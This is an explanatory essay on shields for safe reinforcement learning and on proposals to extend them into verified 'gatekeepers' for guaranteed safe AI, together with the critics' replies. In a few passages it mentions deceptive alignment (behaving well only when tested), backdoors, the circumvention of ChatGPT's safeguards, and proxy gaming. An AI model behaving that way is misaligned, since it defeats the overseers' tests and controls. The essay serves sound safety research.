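# From shielding to gatekeepers in guaranteed safe AI

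## How a shield works and what its guarantee assumes

A shield is a program that sits between a controller and the system under its control, and blocks or replaces any action that could break a stated safety rule. Engineers compute the shield from the safety rule and a model of the surroundings, rather than writing it by hand. They use formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with mathematical proofs of what a program or machine can and cannot do. Most shields so far have been built for agents that learn by trial and error in games and simulations. Researchers who worry about far more capable AI are now interested in the same pattern. They use the name guaranteed safe AI for a family of approaches that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The British research funder ARIA (2024) has launched a programme to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep AI agents within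 agreed guardrails.

In reinforcement learning, the agent (the learning program) observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. The standard mathematical description of this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action in each state. An agent that starts out ignorant has to learn by trying actions, and some of them may do damage. Designers can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in their overview of the field, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent may still choose an unsafe action even when it acts on the best of what it has learned.

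A shield needs the safety rule in a form that a computer can reason about. The rule is usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". So G(level > 0) requires that a water tank never run dry, and a longer formula built from X can require that a valve, once closed, stay closed for two more steps. Logicians call such a rule a safety property. It states that something bad never happens, and a finite record of events is enough to prove a violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because however long the drone has flown, it might still arrive. A shield can help with that goal only indirectly, for instance by keeping the drone from draining its battery on the way.

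### Solving a game against the environment

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, devised shields for hardware designs too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. A real controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, and checking all of it may be hopeless. But a few rules matter most. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. A circuit that ignored the controller and always showed red would obey these rules, so Bloem and colleagues also require minimum interference, which means the shield may change an output only when it must, and then as little as possible.

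*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to learning agents. The designer starts with an abstraction of the environment, which lists a finite set of situations that matter for safety and, for each action in each situation, every situation that could follow. The abstraction can leave out probabilities and anything irrelevant to the rule, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do. A program then turns the temporal-logic rule into a small automaton that tracks whatever the rule requires (how long the valve has been open, say), and pairs each state of the automaton with each situation in the abstraction. These pairs are the positions in a two-player game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with any outcome the abstraction allows. The agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state and wins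 otherwise.

To solve the game, an algorithm looks for the winning region: the states from which the agent has some way of staying safe for ever, whatever the environment does. It begins with all the safe states. It deletes every state in which each available action could lead outside the set, then repeats the deletion on what remains, since a state that survived one pass may have depended on a state that has just gone. When a pass deletes nothing, the algorithm stops. In symbols, with W₀ the set of safe states:

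Wₙ₊₁ = { s in Wₙ : for some action a, every possible successor of s under a lies in Wₙ }

The shield permits an action exactly when all its possible successors lie in the final set. Working backwards lets a shield act early. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the algorithm deletes the states in which braking would come too late, even though nothing bad has happened in them yet.

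A scaled-down version of a tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues illustrates the procedure. The tank has levels 0 to 10 and is safe from 1 to 9. In each step, an open valve adds 1 or 2 units, a closed valve adds none, and demand drains 0 or 1. The level therefore stays the same or rises by 1 or 2 when the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 when it is closed.

| Level | Possible next levels, valve open | Possible next levels, valve closed | What the shield permits |
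|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1 | open only |
| 2 to 7 | same, or up by 1 or 2 | same, or down by 1 | either |
| 8 | 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8 | closed only |
| 9 | 9, 10 or overflow | 8, 9 | closed only |

Each of the nine safe levels has at least one action that is certain to keep the level between 1 and 9, so the first pass deletes nothing and the winning region is the whole safe range. The shield forces the valve open at level 1 and closed at levels 8 and 9. At levels 2 to 7, the agent is free to pursue its reward, for example by saving energy.

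The original tank holds 100 litres, and its valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. An agent that opens the valve may have to accept 6 more litres before it can close the valve again, so the shield has to block this well before the tank is full. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield bars the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

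A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, which later papers call a pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, replaces the agent's choice with a safe action only when that choice is unsafe. Pre-shields suit learning algorithms that accept a mask over their actions. Post-shields work with almost any agent, including one that is already trained, but the agent may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaces, so the shield has to stay on after training.

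One early experiment simulated a car learning to drive around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel image. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Even this toy example shows the method's appeal. The proof concerns the car's position and the walls and doesn't depend on the neural network that was steering, so the same shield would have worked for a much more capable driver.

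### Shields that tolerate some risk

Absolute safety is often too much to ask. A drone operator cannot rule out that another aircraft will behave wildly, and a shield that treats every possible event as if it were going to happen may forbid flying altogether. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore put the probabilities back. For each action a, a model checker (software that computes how probably a model satisfies a formula) works out val(a): the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent can still achieve after taking a. Let optval be the smallest of these values among the available actions. The shield permits a when

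δ · val(a) ≤ optval

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 an action passes if its risk is at most twice the lowest on offer: where the safest action carries a 2% risk, an action at 3% passes and one at 5% does not. Because the test is relative, some action always passes, however dangerous the state. And where one action carries no risk at all, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries some.

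Jansen and colleagues computed risks only 10 steps ahead, because over an endless future even a rare accident becomes almost certain and errors in the model accumulate. They tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, with 300 training games per maze. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its games with the shield and 4% without. The figures were 40% and 4% with two ghosts, and 7% and 1% with three. With four ghosts the agent never won either way, since looking 10 steps ahead does not keep it from being surrounded.

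The formula also assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible after the current step, and Jansen and colleagues concede that a sequence of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. Könighofer and colleagues give a simple example using a shield with a fixed limit on risk instead of a relative one. The limit is 10% over four steps, and each step offers a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. Taking the risky action once and harmless ones afterwards stays within the limit, so the shield permits the risky action, and it does so at every step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster.

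*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a better formula cannot wholly fix this. A classical shield prevents every unsafe state and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. When the shield must instead keep risk within a limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave alone every agent that already respects it. The proof needs only five states. In everyday terms, a fair coin sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a door to disaster, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would take the bad door in only one of the rooms respects the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to reach disaster. When an agent reaches for the bad door on the left, the shield cannot tell from that what the agent would have done on the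 right. Blocking the move may interfere with a safe agent, but a shield that allows the bad door in both rooms also lets through the agent that would take it in either.

Strict guarantees are still possible. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) obtains one by adding information to the states of the MDP, provided the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics. Heck and colleagues construct shields that start strict and permit more as records of the agent's behaviour accumulate, although a permissive shield may need a great many records.

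*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) replaces the verdict of safe or unsafe with a probability. Its shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results, so a car with a noisy camera becomes less likely to accelerate towards a possible obstacle. Such a shield can look several steps ahead only if someone writes the future transitions into its logic program, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes as cumbersome to do exactly.

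### Handing control to a backup

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, trace shielding to the Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering. Simplex combines a powerful but unverified main controller, a simpler verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the main controller could soon cause a violation. The monitor has to look further than the next state because aircraft and cars have momentum. If it waits until the next state is unsafe, there may be no time to avoid it.

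Proving a backup controller safe is difficult when the dynamics are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need that proof. At each step, the main controller proposes a command. The backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, extends the command into a complete plan, such as making the proposed turn and then flying in a circle that crosses no other aircraft's circle. The monitor simulates the plan or, where there is uncertainty, computes every state the plan could lead to. If all the states are acceptable indefinitely, the monitor stores the plan and executes its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the plan it stored earlier.

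The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a stored safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it. In simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16s across a circle caused a collision without the monitor. When the monitor was used, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

Shield synthesis solves the whole game in advance, for every state, whereas this monitor checks one plan at a time while the system runs. Both need a correct model. Mehmood and colleagues state that they assume one, and they do not find the assumption overly burdensome, since conventional control theory also relies on it. That seems fair for aircraft, because engineers have well-tested equations of flight, but less so for systems without such equations.

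### When the model is wrong

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", the mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model labels a collision, but it cannot make a camera recognise another drone. If the model wrongly labels a state harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

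Building the model also takes much of the labour. Synthesis tools can now handle environments with billions of states, and applications have begun to spread from games to robotics and driving. Yet Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning research. Their software, TempestPy, computes a shield and attaches it to standard learning tools in a few lines of code, so the user mainly has to supply the model. This involves deciding which features affect safety, writing down how they change, and mapping each raw observation to a state of the model. Existing methods typically assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is seldom true in practice. The paper instead offers shields for whole sets of possible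 transition probabilities.

The small tank shows how an error in the model can make the guarantee fail. Suppose that demand can drain 2 units in a step, but the engineers who measured it never saw more than 1. At level 2 the shield lets the agent close the valve, and the tank can run empty in a single step. At level 1 the shield forces the valve open, but the tank can still run empty, since 1 unit may come in while 2 go out. The proof remains valid, but it only establishes that the level stays between 1 and 9 if the flows stay within their stated ranges, and here demand can exceed its range.

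The synthesis also makes no provision for observations that contradict the abstraction. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any such observation moves the game into a "paradise state", which counts as a permanent win for the agent. This convention is reasonable because a shield need only be correct in environments that fit the abstraction, but it means the game counts a tank run dry by excess demand as a win. Georgescu and colleagues raise the same problem with a mine pump, which must run when water is high and stop when methane is present. The designer has assumed that high water and methane never occur together, and if they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues add a second program that watches for broken assumptions, pauses the agent, weakens the specification until it is achievable again, and computes a new shield. In the tank, this program would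 notice the error the first time demand drained 2, which is useful if the level was 6 at that moment but too late if the level was 2 and the valve was closed.

If the model is corrected beforehand to let demand drain up to 2, no shield exists. The level can then fall by 1 even with the valve open, so both actions at level 1 can empty the tank, and the algorithm deletes level 1. Level 2 can fall to level 1 whatever the agent does, so the next pass deletes it, and level 3 follows. After eight passes the winning region is empty, so this more cautious model leaves no actions for a shield to permit.

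Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. Similarly, when no action meets its risk limit, TempestPy sensibly permits the least unsafe ones, though the limit then no longer holds. For the tank, the engineers could fit a larger inlet pipe or accept a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose that low inflow and high demand coincide in one step out of ten, independently each time. From level 5 with the valve open, the tank runs dry within five steps only if they coincide in all five, a chance of 1 in 100,000. Most people would accept that risk. But the figure assumes that the steps are independent, and on a cold morning, when everyone in the building wants hot water at once, high demand in one step will probably continue into the next.

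## The case for extending shields into general gatekeepers

Nobody can describe a hospital patient or a national economy in a few lines, the way engineers can describe a water tank, and a mistake by an AI system could do far more damage there. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should still have to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that AI itself could do much of the work needed to meet them. The paper's seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. David Dalrymple, one of its two lead authors, also directed ARIA's gatekeeper programme when it launched.

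### Why the proponents want more than tests

Developers mostly check AI systems by running evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to a model, and by hiring red-teamers, skilled people who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Both methods can reveal problems, but finding none is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple (2024) adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, that users build software that calls a model repeatedly, which puts the model in situations that no evaluation covered.

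Tests can yield an estimate of how often a system fails, but only under strong assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing such a test. The bigger problem is that the result may no longer apply when conditions change, for example if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Powerful AI systems will themselves create unfamiliar situations. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

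Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% now fail per decade. They credit better theory for the improvement. But bridge engineers also test their materials and leave wide safety margins, so the comparison supports combining theory with testing more than it supports proof alone. The paper recommends a portfolio in which tests that need few resources continue alongside more ambitious work on guarantees.

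In his thesis, Dalrymple says he would prefer a guarantee that, for every initial condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of the AI system's run becoming unsafe is at most p%. An evaluation only averages over a finite list of questions. To cover an infinite family, someone has to reason about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, as the designer of a shield does.

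### What a guarantee consists of

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of a policy, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In their notation, A is the set of actions, S the set of world states, O the set of observations, Π the set of policies and M the set of world models. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of subsets of X.

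- The policy, π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), takes the history of observations and actions and returns the probabilities of the next action.
- The world model, m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could follow.
- The specification, ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1.
- The verifier, V : Π × M → P([0, 1]), computes that score, or narrows it down to a range.

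The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a range that society has judged acceptable.

This world model may supply a set of probability distributions for each state and action, where an MDP supplies only one. The designer can then express Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be assigned probabilities, and the verifier has to consider every distribution in the set. For example, the unreliable water tank had a 1 in 100,000 risk of running dry within five steps if low inflow and high demand coincided with a probability of exactly 10% in each step, independently of the other steps. A cautious engineer might say only that this probability lies between 5% and 15%, whatever happened in earlier steps. The worst-case risk is then 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000.

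This weaker bound holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as nothing pushes the probability in any step above 15%. If a cold morning can push it to 60%, the engineer has to widen the range, and the bound rises to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tank passes when the range goes up to 15% but fails when it goes up to 60%, so allowing for more uncertainty weakens the guarantee and can eliminate it.

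Besides proofs, the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows estimates that would become exact if the verifier ran forever. After any finite time, such an estimate can still be wrong by an unknown amount, so "guaranteed" covers assurances of very different strength.

### Three scales of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possibilities for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. They do not place shields on these scales, but the definitions suggest where a classical shield would fall.

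| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong | Likely place of a classical shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: no model, because the rule holds in every possible world | 3 or 4 |
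| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logical rules in which neural networks supply some concepts; 5: AI-written rules whose parts people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people want, in every context | 3 |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests; 4: automated search for failures | 6: an estimate that would become exact with unlimited time; 8: an estimate with a known margin after finite time | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check | 9 |

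The shield's world model is the hardest to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the tank, because nobody derived the limits on demand from physics. An expert has only checked them, which corresponds to level 3. The specification is a hand-written rule about one limited property, which is typical of level 3. The verifier reaches level 9, because solving the game proves that the probability of failure is zero under the model.

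A shield therefore already has a verifier at level 8 or above, which Dalrymple and colleagues require for strong guarantees. It lacks breadth, which the scales do not measure. A hospital gatekeeper with a level 2 world model would score below the tank's shield but be a much greater achievement, because it would need a model of human bodies and behaviour, a definition of harm, and proofs about systems with vastly more states than a tank.

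The proponents think AI can supply much of this. Language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which are code that includes chance and that people can read and audit. Alternatively, a neural network could learn which of many possible theories fit the data, the approach behind Bengio's proposed bounds on harm. People are especially difficult to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing things people might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment the same way, as the agent's opponent in a game. As in the game, the more possibilities the list includes, the less the AI may be allowed to do.

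A specification can sometimes be easier to write when it covers the whole system rather than one component. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian, even though nobody can define in terms of pixels what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This works less well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful may depend on almost anything. A designer can substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may then find ways to satisfy the substitute while still causing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

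The proponents' argument about verification is stronger. A proof can be extremely hard to find, but a few hundred lines of code can check it mechanically. People therefore don't have to trust or understand the AI that finds the proof. They only need to trust the checker and the model and specification that the proof refers to. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose training the proof-finding AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world and has few ways to affect it.

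### ARIA's original gatekeeper

ARIA's programme set out to build and connect these parts. ARIA committed £59 million over four years, and Dalrymple published the first version of the thesis in February 2024. He uses "gatekeeper" both for an AI that guards another AI and for the whole workflow that leads to a safe deployment.

In this workflow, people and AI systems would first write the world model and the specification together. Some of the AI systems would discuss risks and benefits with groups of trusted expert users, while others would extract equations from scientific papers or measurements. People would review every proposed change, as programmers review each other's code. Another AI would then search for a proof that the autonomous system stays within the permitted risk under every initial condition in the model. It would produce a proof certificate, which a small, trusted program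 can check. Meanwhile, a training process similar to reinforcement learning would adapt the autonomous system to perform well and be easier to verify. The operator would deploy the system only after the checker had accepted the certificate.

In Dalrymple's diagram, the AI systems that advise people stay at roughly human level, while the proof searcher and the autonomous system may far exceed it. This design keeps the most capable systems away from the people who decide what counts as safe. It also makes their work the main point of failure, because a valid proof about a bad model would still pass the checker.

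Dalrymple gives an example of a specification. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

E_ω [ there is a person v with Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way all the uncertain facts could turn out, and E_ω is the average over all such ways. The expression in brackets equals 1 if at least one person is harmed with the AI in control but would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, and 0 otherwise. So the rule requires a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

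Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely scenarios. In 50 of them, the same person comes to harm whatever the AI does. In 8, someone comes to harm only because the AI acted, and in 200 the AI prevents an injury. Only the 8 count, so the probability that the AI causes harm is 0.00008 and the system passes. If the AI caused harm in 12 scenarios, the system would fail, even though it would still prevent far more harm than it caused. A scenario also counts only once, whether one person suffers or a million do, so a real specification would need separate limits for disasters.

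Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an AI already balances the power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and almost anything the AI did would look harmless by comparison. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that compares outcomes with a default level of well-being instead. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below that default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. This avoids the blackout problem, but someone has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge". In *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, 2026), Ammann changes the programme's course but keeps a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification.

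In a later revision of the original thesis, Dalrymple aims for world models at levels 2 to 4 and safety guarantees at levels 7 to 9. This relaxes the earlier plan, which relied on proven bounds, since level 7 offers only estimates that become exact in the limit. The revision also calls for a backup policy that takes over when the verifier cannot confirm that the main policy is safe. The backup would perform the task less well but satisfy the specification in more kinds of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that switching the system off is not enough, because nobody should disable the controller of a moving car.

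Proponents also expect economic and political benefits. Evaluators have to repeat their tests for each new AI system, but a specification and a set of proof tools could be reused across many systems, at a lower cost per system. Proof certificates would also let rivals check each other's systems without trusting each other, much as inspections have supported nuclear treaties. Dalrymple hopes such certificates could make cooperation between AI developers rational. In his simple game-theoretic model, developers could agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. These thresholds depend on his assumptions about accidents and about how bad it would be to lose a race, so they are illustrative and not a forecast of what developers would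 do.

### What gatekeepers owe to shields

Gatekeepers closely resemble shields, but the proposals for them show little documented influence from shielding research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* neither discusses shielding by name nor cites the 2017 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues that introduced shields for learning agents. It does cite a closely related paper, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), as one of several examples of algorithms with quantitative guarantees. Sebastian Junges and Nils Jansen later worked on the probabilistic shields that compare the risks of different actions.

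Junges and colleagues consider a robot that has to cross a room while a janitor moves around at random. The robot's designers know the probabilities of the janitor's movements, but the robot has to learn how much fuel it uses on each type of floor. Before it starts learning, a solver computes a set of permitted actions for each state, such that every policy using only these actions keeps the probability of a collision within a limit. The robot then learns freely within this set. In a test with 625 states and a 10% limit, the robot found the safe policy that used the least fuel in its first round of learning.

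The solver cannot simply permit every action that some safe policy uses. Junges and colleagues give an example with two decisions, two options for each, and a 30% limit on risk. Three of the four combinations are safe, and the fourth carries a 36% risk. Each option belongs to at least one safe combination, but if the solver permits them all, the agent can choose the unsafe one. The solver therefore has to forbid an option that is safe in other combinations. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so Junges and colleagues compute one set of permitted actions at a time and repeat if the resulting policy performs too poorly. Their largest test had 1,495 states.

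In the later revision of ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple lists "Probabilistic Shielding" as one of three example methods for training policies, citing Jansen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Shielding is meant to make training more efficient by preventing the policy from trying actions that the verifier would reject. Dalrymple was more guarded in the earlier version, where he wrote that a verifier used this way would have to be sound, fast and differentiable (so that a training algorithm could calculate how small changes in the policy affect the result), and that this combination might be out of reach for realistic world models. For runtime checks, both versions use the black-box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, in which a monitor approves a command only if a backup controller could still recover afterwards.

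The remaining connection between shields and gatekeepers is their similar structure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that "any output must be approved by the verifier", which could also describe a post-shield. Both designs base safety on a model and a rule, and neither requires understanding the agent's neural network. But this similarity doesn't show that one design came from the other. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that the three-part architecture is new, and they trace it back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. The success of shields in games and simulations is also only limited evidence for gatekeepers, because it shows that the logic works when a good model exists, and the hard part for a gatekeeper is obtaining that model.

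The two designs can also differ in what they approve. A shield approves single actions, while ARIA's main workflow verifies a whole policy before deployment. Checking single actions is often easier because the verifier only has to consider the current situation. Dalrymple notes that covering every possible situation in advance could require exponential computation. But under a shield with a fixed limit on the risk of each action, small risks accumulate. If it approves 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues avoids this by requiring every approved plan to be safe in all the outcomes the model allows. Dalrymple's version requires only that the backup controller be "very likely" to recover, so its designers would have to track the total risk.

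Verifying the whole policy limits the total risk directly and causes no delay while the system runs, but the proof has to cover every situation the policy might encounter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system for a fixed period, after which an operator could either verify it again or switch it to a safe mode. This would suit a power grid, where human operators can take over when the period ends. It would help less with an AI that designs medicines, since patients may keep taking a drug long after the AI has stopped.

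## The case for keeping guarantees to bounded systems

Most critics of guaranteed safe AI like formal verification but object to extending it from systems with clear boundaries, such as a water tank or a piece of software, to AI that acts on people, economies or living things. A shield is only as good as its model and its rule, and the critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough version of either for such an AI.

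Andrew Dickson makes this case in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes it more briefly and bluntly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers both. Ammann co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and now directs ARIA's programme.

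### Proofs about models

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the design of the lander's computer system would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

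Dickson adds that nobody sells a self-driving car with a proof that it will not crash, although such a proof would be very valuable. This argument is weaker now that AI can do much of the proving, but making proofs easier would not give anyone a better model of other drivers.

Dickson also reads the proponents as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suné, a computer scientist who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the specification can itself allow some probability of harm. This is true of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, but Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had earlier written of AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". Dickson considers rough estimates of failure rates a much more reasonable goal. The remaining dispute is about how much to trust a probability that comes from a model.

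Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect, but argues that a model can be inexact and still be right. If a model puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees, a proof that relies only on this limit will hold as long as the limit does. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It allows everything that can happen, along with some things that can't.

It is hard to find limits that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. When the engineers of the small water tank widened the limit on demand by one unit, the shield had no safe actions left. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Ammann's own illustration is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with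 three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot shows that a crude model can produce good performance, but that is much easier than finding limits that always hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more surprisingly, that if AI can become as dangerous as people fear, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans in the real world. But the model such an AI needs may not be enough for a safety guarantee. A guarantee has to account for every way the system could cause harm, while a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can change it partway through. Its model could cover only that plan, and might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. An AI with an inaccurate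 model could also do great harm through a plan that fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because outsiders can then challenge them. But some methods need fewer assumptions than others. For example, regulators approve medicines largely based on clinical trials, which don't require a model of the human body because they take place in real bodies. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

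Even with a good model, a proof must apply to the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a device has the same circuits as the one in the proof, with no defects or secret backdoors. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. Her later thesis for ARIA still lists this as an open challenge.

### Living things and missing measurements

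Both sides discuss DNA synthesis at length. Laboratories can order DNA made to any design, and a malicious customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate it in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a description of the body's initial state. In 2024, Google scientists published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and it took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of one brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives. Hatfield-Dodds says a related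 proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann replies that a safety check could show that a virus can't infect people without predicting the course of an illness. It would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Each pair requires a model of a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but if the protein models were sound, it would never pass an infectious virus.

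This is the best example in the debate of a coarse model replacing an impossible one, though Ammann concedes that her wider plan for screening DNA is beyond current capabilities. DNA can also do harm without causing an infection. A sequence could code for a toxin, or, as Dickson points out, someone could insert it directly into a person's cells with a gene-editing tool. Each danger needs its own check, and nobody can prove that the list of dangers is complete.

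Omohundro narrows the task much further. In a comment on Ammann's post, he explains that a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. He and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. This looks feasible because it is close to an ordinary shield, with a model that covers only the machine and a rule that is just a list. But the board still has to decide which sequences are safe, and a researcher who designs a new one has to wait for its decision.

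Missing data are a problem even when the science is good. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a perfect understanding of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They would infer these facts from observations and allow for uncertainty. Dickson objects that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. Ammann answers that complete data are critical only for exact predictions, and that a limit on some quantity is often enough.

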